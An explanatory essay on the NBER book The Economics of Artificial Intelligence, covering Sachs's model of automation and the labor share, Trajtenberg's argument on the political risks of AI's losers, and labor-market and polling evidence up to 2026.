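# Trajtenberg, Stevenson and Sachs on the political economy of AI and the meaning of work

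## The 2017 conference, its book and the ideas the three chapters share

*The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* is a collection of papers on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect growth, work, markets and economic research. It came out in 2019 and grew out of a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, held in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. Three of its chapters discuss how society will respond to AI. Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University argues that automation tends to shift income from workers to the owners of capital. Manuel Trajtenberg of Tel Aviv University doubts that the people who lose from AI will accept their losses. Betsey Stevenson of the University of Michigan separates the problem of distributing income from that of living well without a job.

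The three wrote separately, and only Sachs built a mathematical model, but they leaned on the same few ideas from the economics of technology.

### A research agenda for twenty years

Three University of Toronto economists, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, organized the meeting and later edited the book. Economists had written little about AI by then, and most of that work relied on data about older machines such as factory robots. In *Introduction*, the book's opening chapter, the organizers recall asking the people they invited to think back to 1995, when the internet was about to transform one industry after another, and to consider what would have happened to research on the internet if leading economists had met that year to plan it. They wanted about 30 economists to plan two decades of research on AI.

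That aim explains the book's odd mix of chapters. The organizers asked each author for ideas on a topic close to the author's expertise, assigned every paper a discussant, and encouraged informed speculation over finished studies. Machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov described what the technology could do and what it might do soon. The editors put few constraints on what people wrote up. Some discussants commented on their assigned paper, others wrote about something that had come up at the conference, and a few chapters are papers that nobody had presented. The editors concede that the chapters on jobs and growth are speculative, because AI had not yet spread far enough for anyone to measure its effects directly.

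Two of the three chapters began as replies to other papers. The programme for NBER's 2017 conference, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Trajtenberg as discussant to the economic historian Joel Mokyr and Stevenson as discussant to David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sachs had his own slot, titled "Income Distribution". The book contains neither Mokyr's paper nor Autor's.

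The abstracts preserved in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) fill some of the gap. Mokyr argued that nothing in technology itself requires growth in economic welfare to slow down, though institutions might become a serious concern. In *AI as the next GPT* (2017), Trajtenberg started from the institutions, accepting Mokyr's lesson that gloomy prophecies about great inventions rarely come true and asking what governments would have to do differently this time. ("GPT" here means general purpose technology, not the family of AI models.) Autor and Anna Salomons had compared productivity and employment in 19 countries over more than 35 years. Employment fell in the industries where productivity rose, but a country's total employment generally grew along with its overall productivity, because higher incomes led people to spend more on what other industries produced. Stevenson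 doesn't cite that study in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (2019), but her optimism about jobs in the long run is similar.

In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trajtenberg's essay is chapter 6, the last in the part on AI as a general purpose technology. Stevenson's is chapter 7, the first in the part on growth, jobs and inequality, and is seven pages long. Sachs's is chapter 13, in the same part.

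Agrawal and his fellow editors connect Trajtenberg's subject, political economy, with Stevenson's, the meaning of work. They call the discussion of meaning "a direct consequence of concerns about the impact of AI on jobs", and they tie it to politics through a comment by Patrick Francois, an economist at the University of British Columbia. Francois imagined machines that beat people at every task. People would still have to set the machines' goals, and he described that remaining work as "almost political". If it were the only work that still needed people, the question of who has a say in politics would be nearly the same as the question of what people do with their days. The editors present Francois's comment as another angle on both Stevenson's issues and Trajtenberg's, though the link is loose because he was commenting on a paper about economic growth.

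### General purpose technologies

The first idea the chapters share is that of a general purpose technology, which Trajtenberg and Timothy Bresnahan set out in a 1995 paper. Such a technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The steam engine and the computer are standard examples.

Electric motors show why the third trait matters so much. They cut factories' energy bills, but most of the productivity gain came from the freedom to redesign factories and put them in new places. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. But somebody had to think of this, and then owners had to rebuild or replace factories that still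 worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, decades after the first commercial power stations. They attribute it to the new kind of factory that the electric dynamo made possible, which saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker.

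Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson applied the same reasoning to AI in the book's first chapter. Measured productivity growth had halved over the previous decade even as AI systems improved quickly. They judged that the most likely explanation was a delay, because firms had not yet made the complementary changes in skills, processes and business models. They noted that in the last wave of computerization, firms invested about ten times as much in intangible changes of this kind as in hardware. Rebecca Henderson, their discussant, agreed and added that she was just as worried about "the transition problem at the societal level". Trajtenberg's chapter returns throughout to a similar worry, that a technology can make a country richer over forty years and still ruin the working life of someone who is fifty when it arrives.

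In 2017 Trajtenberg presumed that AI could become a general purpose technology. A 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, tested generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) for wide adoption, knock-on inventions and continual improvement, and found "suggestive evidence" of all three. Adoption is the hardest of these to measure. A representative survey by the U.S. Census Bureau found that roughly 17 percent of American firms were using AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues think the gap is mostly because McKinsey's respondents came heavily from large corporations, which seem to use AI far more than small firms do. Even the lower figure covers all kinds of AI and counts a firm however little it uses the technology, so neither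 figure measures how far firms have reorganized their work, which was the slow part with electricity.

### The labor share and the two forces that move it

The labor share is the part of national income, or of one sector's income, that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes it as the workers' percentage of one giant paycheck. The remaining income, which consists of profits, dividends, rents and interest, is the capital share.

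Statisticians calculate the labor share in more than one way. Sachs (2019), in *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income*, divides employees' compensation by the sum of that compensation and operating surplus, which is roughly what business owners have left after paying workers and suppliers. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), divides compensation by the value of the sector's output. The two methods give different levels, so a figure from one can't be used to check a figure from the other. Sachs also argues for a broader notion of capital that includes human capital, meaning the skill people gain through education and training. This skill earns a return like any other investment, so part of a surgeon's salary, for example, would count as capital income.

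Chapter 8, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, contains the book's main account of what makes the labor share rise or fall. They had no slot on the conference programme, but their framework appears throughout the volume. They treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* that the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage works against displacement. This reinstatement effect tends to push the labor share back up.

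An example much simpler than their model shows how the two forces combine. Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, each worth $1, and whoever performs a task gets the dollar. People do 60 tasks and machines do 40, so the labor share is 60 percent. If machines take over 10 of the people's tasks, workers earn $50 of the $100 and the labor share drops to 50 percent.

Automation also makes production cheaper, and the economy may grow as a result. If every task comes to be worth $1.20, total income is $120 and workers are back to earning $60, but their share is still 50 percent. Growth of this kind can restore what workers earn without restoring their share of income, and much of the argument about automation arises because some people look at earnings and others at the share.

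Suppose instead that tasks stay at $1 and inventors and firms create 10 new ones that only people can do. Workers again earn $60, but out of $110, which is about 55 percent. Getting back to 60 percent would take 25 new tasks, since 75 is 60 percent of 125. In this toy economy, replacing lost tasks one for one restores all of the workers' lost income but only part of their lost share. The example also assumes that displaced workers can do the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that workers may lack the skills that new technologies require, and that firms may automate too much, at the expense of other technologies that would have raised productivity more.

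All three arguments depend on whether automation displaces workers faster than new tasks employ them. Sachs thinks automation is probably the biggest reason for the fall in the labor share, which implies that displacement has been outpacing new tasks for some time. In Trajtenberg's version, AI displaces x percent of workers, new occupations arise for y percent, and what matters is x minus y. He reported the prevailing view that x would be larger than with earlier general purpose technologies and that y could not make up for it, because AI would be able to do most of the new tasks too. Stevenson expects new jobs to appear in the long run but worries about the disruption before they do. If new tasks keep pace with displacement, the shift of income that Sachs describes stalls, there are fewer of the angry losers who concern Trajtenberg, and life without a job remains hypothetical for most people.

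The evidence up to 2019 pointed more to displacement than to the creation of new work. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attributed the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. This evidence is indirect because they inferred the changes in tasks from industry-level data.

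The labor share has kept falling since. In the second quarter of 2026 it reached 52.9 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which GDN Online reports as the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter it was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier. The decline is consistent with the displacement explanation, but also with weaker unions and globalization. It also began decades before generative AI, so the 2026 record low alone cannot establish what AI has done.

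### What "AI" meant in 2017, and what has changed

The editors distinguished three meanings of AI. Most contributors meant machine learning, a branch of computational statistics used for prediction, which here means using available information to fill in missing information. Recognizing a face in a photograph and translating a sentence are both predictions in this sense. Some chapters touched on artificial general intelligence, a system that would equal or exceed human intelligence, but none made it the main subject. Many chapters used "AI" to mean automation, which Sachs defines as the replacement of human labor by machines and code.

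The data mostly covered a narrow kind of automation. No public dataset recorded which firms used AI, so researchers studied factory robots, for which an industry federation published shipment figures. These robots take over predictable manual work in manufacturing, such as welding car doors. A machine that writes may not affect employment in the same way or affect the same people.

Machines can now write, and Baily and colleagues describe generative AI matching human performance on one kind of test after another, including competition-level mathematics. They also describe agents, which are systems that choose and carry out many steps toward a goal. These agents debug and test software, book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. Growth in demand for computer programmers slowed noticeably after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to research they cite. Programming was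 the sort of skilled, well-paid work that earlier automation had mostly spared.

The NBER has since held a successor conference, at Stanford University on 18 and 19 September 2025 (NBER, *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025*, 2025). Agrawal organized it with Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. This time, the three explain in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they told participants to assume that a data center could hold millions of systems as able as the world's best minds in virtually every intellectual field, and to work out what followed. The accompanying research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), includes income distribution, human well-being and the transition itself among its nine "Grand Challenges".

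Stevenson returned with a chapter on meaning, and Restrepo with a model of the long run under artificial general intelligence. His earlier work with Acemoglu had treated new tasks as the main force offsetting automation. In the new model, people keep some role in the economy, but their wages may converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate their abilities, and the labor share approaches zero.

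## Sachs: automation moves income from workers to owners of capital

Sachs set out to explain why labor's share of income had already begun to fall, whereas Restrepo's model describes where it may end up. In Robert Solow's textbook model of growth, output per worker and wages rise at the same steady rate, so workers and owners of capital keep constant shares of income. Economists call this balanced growth, and American statistics seemed to fit it for decades. But since about 2000, output per worker has kept growing while pay per worker has stagnated. Sachs thinks balanced growth "was always a mirage" because automation had been cutting labor's share long before 2000, though the national average didn't show it.

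The average looked steady, falling by about one point in half a century. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, puts the labor share of American nonfarm business at 65 percent in the early 1950s. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 63.9 percent for the first quarter of 2000, from an older version of the same official series.

Sachs divides the economy into five sectors to show how the labor share changed in each. Goods production (farming, mining, construction and manufacturing) has the most predictable work and needs the least formal education, so it should be the easiest to automate. Its labor share fell from 61.7 percent in 1987 to 48.9 percent by the mid-2010s. In basic business services, such as shops, warehouses, transport and utilities, the share fell from 66.3 to 60.1 percent. It didn't change in personal services, and it rose in professional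 services and government. Meanwhile, output and jobs moved out of goods production and into professional services, which had been automated the least.

The usual statistics hide part of the shift as well, Sachs adds, because they leave the return on human capital in the labor share.

The sector figures fit Sachs's account, but they start in 1987, so they cover only the last thirteen years of the period when the decline was supposedly hidden. He also does not calculate how much of the decline the shift between sectors hid.

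Economists use the term "stylized facts" for broad regularities that a theory ought to reproduce. In place of the old ones, which included stable shares for labor and capital, Sachs proposes five:

1. Capital's share of income rises over time in sectors that automate, especially if capital includes human capital.
2. Low-skilled workers' share of national income falls, and high-skilled workers' share rises.
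3. Sectors automate at different times, as machines spread from simple, predictable tasks to skilled, less predictable ones.
4. Automation reflects the growing weight of science in the economy. (American spending on research and development roughly doubled from the early 1950s, from 1.3 to 2.6 percent of GDP.)
5. AI is likely to shift income from medium-skilled and high-skilled workers to the owners of business capital, meaning equipment, buildings and intellectual property.

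The fifth is really a forecast, and a departure from the second, because it predicts that educated workers will start to lose.

### How much the schooling figures prove

For the second fact, Sachs says the share of American labor income going to workers without a bachelor's degree "plummeted", from 72.7 percent in 1975 to 46.1 percent about forty years later. But their share of all workers also fell, from 83.4 to 64.3 percent.

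Sachs doesn't separate the two effects, but his percentages make it possible. In 1975 the average worker without a degree earned 0.87 times the overall average, against 1.43 times for a worker with a bachelor's degree and 1.95 times for one with an advanced degree. If those ratios had still applied to the 2016 workforce, workers without a degree would have received about 49 percent of earnings. The change in how many workers have degrees therefore accounts for almost 24 points of the 27-point fall, and lower relative pay for about 3.

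Relative pay did worsen, but much less sharply. In the same figures, workers with a bachelor's degree earned about 64 percent more than those without one in 1975, and about 83 percent more by 2016. The average real earnings of workers without a degree have not risen since the mid-1970s.

None of this rules out automation as a cause. People may have gone to college because machines were making life without a degree less rewarding, as Sachs's model predicts. They may also have gone because governments spent more on education, and his exhibit doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

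### The model

Sachs starts with the goods-producing sector. Output Q depends on production tasks P (assembling a car, say), nonproduction tasks N (such as management and sales) and buildings B:

Q = P^a N^b B^(1−a−b)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics. In a competitive market, each of the three ingredients receives a fixed share of income, equal to its exponent. If a is 0.4, whoever performs the production tasks collects 40 percent of all income.

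Unskilled workers, L_U, can do only production tasks. Machines, M, can do them too, and each unit of machinery does the work of t workers:

P = L_U + tM

Machines can't yet do the nonproduction tasks, so workers with a bachelor's degree do them all, and N = L_I. Owners divide a fixed stock of capital between buildings and machines, so K = B + M.

Will they buy any machines? One more unit of buildings earns (1−a−b)Q/B. One more unit of machinery earns t times the unskilled wage, because it replaces t workers, and that wage is aQ/P. Before anyone has automated anything, B equals K and P equals L_U. Setting the two returns equal gives the level of t at which machines start to pay:

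t = ((1−a−b)/a) × (L_U/K)

The threshold is higher where unskilled workers are plentiful and capital is scarce, because their labor is cheap and a machine has to be very good to compete with it.

Sachs gives no numerical example of this basic version, but it is easy to make one. Let a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, with two units of unskilled workers, one of intermediate workers and two of capital. The threshold is then 0.75. Suppose engineers now produce a machine with t = 1.5. Owners convert buildings into machines until both earn the same return, which happens when P is twice B, with about 0.57 units of capital in machines and 1.43 in buildings. Setting output without machines at 100, incomes change as follows:

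| Income | No machines | t = 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled workers | 40.0 | 29.2 | −10.8 |
| Intermediate workers | 30.0 | 31.3 | +1.3 |
| Owners of capital | 30.0 | 43.8 | +13.8 |
| Total | 100.0 | 104.3 | +4.3 |

In Sachs's model, automation raises output and the intermediate wage by 4.3 percent each but lowers the unskilled wage by 27 percent. Capital's share of income rises from 30 to 42 percent, and the extra 12 points are income from machines that do production tasks. The winners gain 15.1 percent of initial output and the losers lose 10.8 percent, so a transfer could leave everybody better off, but nothing in the model makes the winners pay it.

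With a mediocre machine, the gain in output is smaller relative to the fall in the unskilled wage. At t = 1, just past the threshold, output rises by only 0.7 percent while the unskilled wage falls by 12 percent.

More investment doesn't restore the unskilled wage either. Once owners use machines, that wage must equal the return on capital divided by t, since nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. High returns may encourage owners to save and invest until the return falls back to its original level. In the example, the unskilled wage is then half what it was originally, if nobody has changed their level of education. Restrepo's later model has a similar limit on everyone's wages.

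### Schooling, research and two simulations

In Sachs's model, workers can avoid this loss of income through education. Households and governments divide their savings between business capital and education. Training an unskilled worker to the intermediate level has a fixed cost, which includes the earnings the student gives up. In equilibrium both investments earn the same return, so the wage gap between intermediate and unskilled workers equals the rate of return on capital times the cost of the education.

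Better machines raise both sides of that equation. They increase the return on business capital, which shifts savings away from education, but they also widen the wage gap, which makes education a better investment. Sachs expects the second effect to be stronger in practice, as it is in the example above, where the return on capital rises by 46 percent and the wage gap by 67 percent. As more people study, unskilled workers become scarcer and the gap narrows again.

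The fuller model adds people with advanced degrees, who work in research, university teaching, health care and consulting. Research improves the machines, so next period's t equals this period's t, minus some depreciation, plus what the researchers produce. Automation therefore depends on how many people do research and how productive they are. Sachs also allows for AI that does research itself, in which case the inventors of very smart machines "will eventually put themselves out of business", or at least lower their own wages.

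Sachs runs two simulations. In the first, researchers become permanently more productive in period 5, and machines compete only with unskilled workers. People see the change coming and start studying before it arrives. Unskilled wages fall and other wages rise, but the increase in education then pushes relative wages back toward their original levels. Sachs compares this to the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

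In the second simulation, machines also learn intermediate tasks, starting in period 10. A bachelor's degree no longer protects workers from automation, so students who get one go on to an advanced degree, and workers with only a bachelor's degree disappear from the model. The labor share dips around period 5, rises sharply around period 10 as skilled wages rise, and ends far lower once enough people have earned advanced degrees to bring those wages down. The labor share also falls markedly in the first simulation. Education can therefore narrow the wage gap between workers while a growing share of total income still goes to capital.

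Sachs acknowledges that this work is preliminary. He hasn't fitted the model to American data, and he describes his conclusions as "wholly qualitative", so the periods don't correspond to years. The model assumes that everyone can earn any degree. Sachs notes that if only some people have the aptitude for advanced study, their wage premium would last and the gap wouldn't close. The list of tasks is also fixed, so the model leaves out the new work that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the main counterweight to automation.

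### Other reasons the labor share may have fallen

Sachs says that growing monopoly power, weaker unions and trade could also explain the fall in the labor share. He doesn't test automation against them, and his sector figures aren't enough to do so. Factories were easy to automate, but they were also unionized and exposed to foreign competition, so automation, trade and weaker unions would each lead us to expect the labor share to fall most in goods production.

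A firm with little competition can charge well above its costs and keep the difference as profit, which lowers labor's share of income even without automation. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that after-tax corporate profits rose from 5.8 percent of American GDP in 2000 to 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, GDP grew by 53.5 percent before adjusting for inflation, while profits grew by 303 percent in computers and electronics, 292 percent in chemicals (mostly drugs), and 590 percent in fossil fuels. AI is an obvious candidate to explain the growth in computers and electronics, but patents and energy prices seem likelier explanations than robots for the growth in chemicals and fossil fuels. Sachs lists monopoly profits on patents among what his model still has to account for.

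Part of the decline in the labor share may come from a change in accounting. Statisticians used to treat a company's spending on software and research as a running cost, and now treat it as investment. This raises measured income and assigns the addition to capital, so the labor share falls even though workers earn the same amount. Sachs cites a paper by Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng on this explanation. He wants intellectual property counted as capital because its growth is part of his argument, but if the accounting change explains much of the decline, the displacement of workers explains less of it.

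The Economic Policy Institute's *The pressing threat to workers isn't AI, it's unbalanced employer power* challenges Sachs more directly. The institute, an American think tank, blames policy decisions that weakened unions, let the minimum wage erode and tolerated high unemployment. Economists who assume that labor markets are competitive think only supply and demand can move wages. When they see less educated workers falling behind, they infer that demand for those workers fell, and usually attribute this to technology. The institute considers the direct evidence for such a fall very thin. It believes that employers have considerable power because changing jobs takes time and may mean a longer commute and new health insurance. Bargaining then determines where wages settle within a range.

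Sachs's model assumes that every worker earns exactly what the last worker adds to output. This assumption rules out unions and minimum wages as a rival explanation for the shift of income from workers to owners of capital, which is a gap in his argument.

The institute's argument from timing is weaker. It observes that productivity grew slowly in the 2000s and 2010s, when workers did badly, and quickly in the late 1990s, when low unemployment gave most workers healthy raises. If technology were to blame, it argues, workers should have done worse when productivity grew faster. But automation can harm workers even when productivity grows slowly. The mediocre machine in the example above raised output by less than 1 percent and cut the unskilled wage by 12 percent.

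The Economic Policy Institute (2026) repeated in May that "excess employer power" is the root cause. Record-low labor shares alongside relatively low unemployment seem to count against that view, since low unemployment is supposed to strengthen workers. One answer is that unemployment can be low because few firms are firing, and workers still have little leverage if few are hiring. Axios reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly since the pandemic. The institute also accepts that powerful employers often use new technology to claim more of what a firm produces, so employer power and automation can work together. AI would then reduce the labor share more in a country with weak unions than in one with strong unions.

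### The forecast against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Sachs's forecast has two parts: income will move toward capital, and this time educated workers will be the ones who lose it.

The first part has held up well. The nonfarm labor share reached a record low, just under 53 percent, in the second quarter of 2026. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series, which includes farms, the share fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that real hourly compensation fell by 0.1 percent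 over the year to the second quarter.

The second part is harder to judge. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It was produced by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced. That shortfall depends on how one draws the trend line, but the drop of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 does not. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The drop came more from reduced hiring than from layoffs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

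Their figures on job postings are somewhat better evidence about AI because they compare industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries where firms use AI widely, but it barely moved in the broader economy.

Other studies also find the damage among beginners. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) discusses *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to study young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The number of these workers has fallen noticeably, mainly because firms hire them less often, though the pandemic boom is a rival explanation here too. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and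 earnings by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares the position of computer science graduates to that of people who graduate into a major recession.

If these findings last, they matter a great deal for Sachs's model, in which workers protect themselves from automation by getting a degree. In his second simulation, a bachelor's degree no longer provides that protection and people move on to advanced degrees, but the American studies are too recent to show whether advanced degrees will pay off.

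Workers without degrees seem to be finding jobs more easily. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists a September 2026 Wall Street Journal story that describes their job market as one of the best in years. Easier hiring doesn't necessarily mean good pay, however, and one study of wages contradicts Sachs on who loses. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used usage records from Anthropic's Claude to sort 321 occupations by exposure to AI, then compared their pay and employment before and after 2023. Real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant effect.

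Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, suggest that firms are capturing the gains from AI by holding down wages. This supports Sachs's claim that income moves to owners of capital and contradicts his claim about skill, although the records come from a single company's AI system. Their finding on employment is easier to reconcile with the studies of graduates, because an occupation that keeps its experienced staff and stops hiring beginners loses few jobs in the first years.

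Better data would help, because federal surveys often record only whether a firm uses AI and don't connect that to what happens to its workers, as Beech (2026) explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*.

The effects measured so far are also small next to the fall in the labor share, which has dropped by about 11 points since 2000. Edlich and Slok put lost wages at $28 billion a year, which they call a conservative estimate. That is less than 0.1 percent of an economy of about $33 trillion. If all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs were due to AI and each would have paid $100,000, the loss would be $150 billion, or just under 0.5 percent. AI can also lower the labor share even if no one loses a job or misses a raise, because the new income it generates may go to the shareholders of chip and cloud companies. That effect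 would not show up in studies of wages and hiring.

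## Trajtenberg: the losers will no longer accept their losses

In Sachs's model, the people who gain from automation could compensate those who lose and still be better off, but nothing forces them to. Trajtenberg argues that workers in a modern democracy won't accept the losses that nineteenth-century weavers had to accept, so governments should try to keep AI from creating so many losers in the first place.

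### From lost jobs to political danger

Trajtenberg begins by saying that every general purpose technology creates winners and losers. The winners build the technology or adopt it early. They tend to be young, entrepreneurial and technically trained, like the workforce of Silicon Valley, and some of their money goes to venture capitalists, patent lawyers and the owners of expensive restaurants and gyms. The losers work in sectors that can't benefit from the technology or where it makes their skills obsolete. They tend to be middle-aged and less educated than average, and to live in places with few other kinds of employer.

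The welfare state exists partly to look after these people. In Trajtenberg's view, it works reasonably well in mild recessions and for small groups in temporary trouble, but badly when a whole kind of work disappears.

AI could make that happen to many more people if the share of workers it displaces (x) far exceeds the share whom new occupations employ (y). Trajtenberg takes this large gap from the prevailing view at the conference and does not derive it or estimate either number. He also accepts that such gloomy forecasts rarely come true, so his argument is only that mass displacement will be politically dangerous if it comes.

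For politics, though, the size of x and who gets the new jobs may matter more than x − y. Suppose AI displaces 20 percent of workers and new occupations employ another 20 percent. The shortfall is zero, but if the new jobs go mostly to young people in other cities, many of the displaced workers will still be angry. So the political argument depends less on the gloomy forecast than Trajtenberg suggests.

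His next premise is that people live longer, so someone in their fifties can expect to live another 25 to 30 years. A permanent layoff at that age is a disaster for the person and a long-term cost to the state. The state already has more pensioners to support, and lower birth rates have left fewer workers to pay for them.

Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same birth rates. He expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs, unless they change their immigration policies drastically. Both could be right, because a shortage of nurses doesn't help a 55-year-old bookkeeper who can't become one.

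Trajtenberg's most original premise is the "democratization of expectations". As countries grew richer and more democratic, their citizens came to believe they had a right to a say in decisions that affect them and to a share of economic growth. He considers this a very good thing, but it means losers no longer suffer quietly.

Trajtenberg contrasts today's losers with the Luddites, the skilled British textile workers who attacked machines in the early nineteenth century. Few people could vote then, and most were too busy meeting their basic needs to do much about their fate. Autor points out that the Luddites' fear was justified, since working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds. Today's losers have heard promises that the gains will eventually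 reach them, and Trajtenberg thinks they have good reason to doubt it.

The danger is greatest when the split between winners and losers coincides with the political divide. Trajtenberg warns that the split may then threaten "the very fabric of democracy".

### What automation has done to voting so far

Trajtenberg says this danger had recently become evident in America and Europe, presumably meaning Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote, but he cites no research. Later work partly supports him. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) summarizes studies in which the spread of industrial robots raised support for the far right and for economic nationalism.

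But workers kept blaming trade and immigration, rather than machines, for their insecurity. Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment, but it never gained wide support. Trajtenberg expects discontent to force governments into real change, but this evidence suggests it could just as easily force them into the wrong change. Tariffs may satisfy voters who blame imports, even though they do little for workers replaced by machines.

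Antoniades and colleagues found a different pattern for AI when they compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They measured AI adoption by how much AI-related vacancies tightened the local job market. Where that measure rose by one standard deviation, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points. They suggest that moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a stronger local economy, and that AI jobs attracted educated workers, who lean left.

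The effect is surprisingly large, given that one standard deviation is a rise of only about 0.1 percent in AI's share of vacancies. More importantly, AI vacancies show where the winners are, so they provide little evidence of how the losers vote. The election also came before most of the evidence on graduates' difficulties finding work. And because the Democrats held the presidency in 2024, the result could reflect support for the incumbent party as much as for the left.

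Workers close to AI may not think of themselves as losers. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, reports that highly exposed workers tend to expect better pay and prospects. It argues that exposure is therefore more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it. If these workers are wrong about their prospects, they may have helped to vote down protection they later need.

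### Fear has arrived before most of the job losses

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of U.S. workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In October, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) described a survey of more than 7,300 adults in which sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. This is very close to what Trajtenberg feared, that citizens would see the gains coming and assume someone else would get them.

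The losses economists have measured are still modest, so much of this is fear of what may happen. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, suggest that AI may be making people less confident before it takes their jobs.

Young adults are also becoming more worried, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026). Trajtenberg saw the young as the likely winners. Their worry fits the fall in entry-level hiring, so his picture of the typical loser as a middle-aged worker without much education may be out of date.

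Fear alone can have political effects. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) draws on a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaced labor were less satisfied with democracy than those who thought it created work. Discontented people may simply be more pessimistic about AI, so the researchers also ran experiments in Britain and the United States, each with about 1,200 people. Participants who were told that AI replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy, and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments, than those who were told that it creates them.

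The last finding is awkward for Trajtenberg, who expects losers to speak up. He takes the idea of voice from Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, but Hirschman argued that unhappy people can also leave, which in politics may mean not voting.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found a similar reluctance in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who had read no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and about 45 percent said they would sign a petition. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample signed one.

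The other participants first read a fictitious political statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention by 6.7 points, but optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues think results like these help explain why parties had mostly avoided the subject. Voters wanted intervention, but a politician who raised the issue couldn't count on mobilizing them.

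Parties have found it harder to avoid since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, calls AI anxiety a major issue of the midterm campaign, along with the backlash against data centers. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. People also object to data centers because of electricity bills, water and noise, so this opposition isn't necessarily anger about jobs. CBS News (2026) attributes the defeat of the president's party to economic issues in general, so we can't learn much from the midterms about how AI's losers vote.

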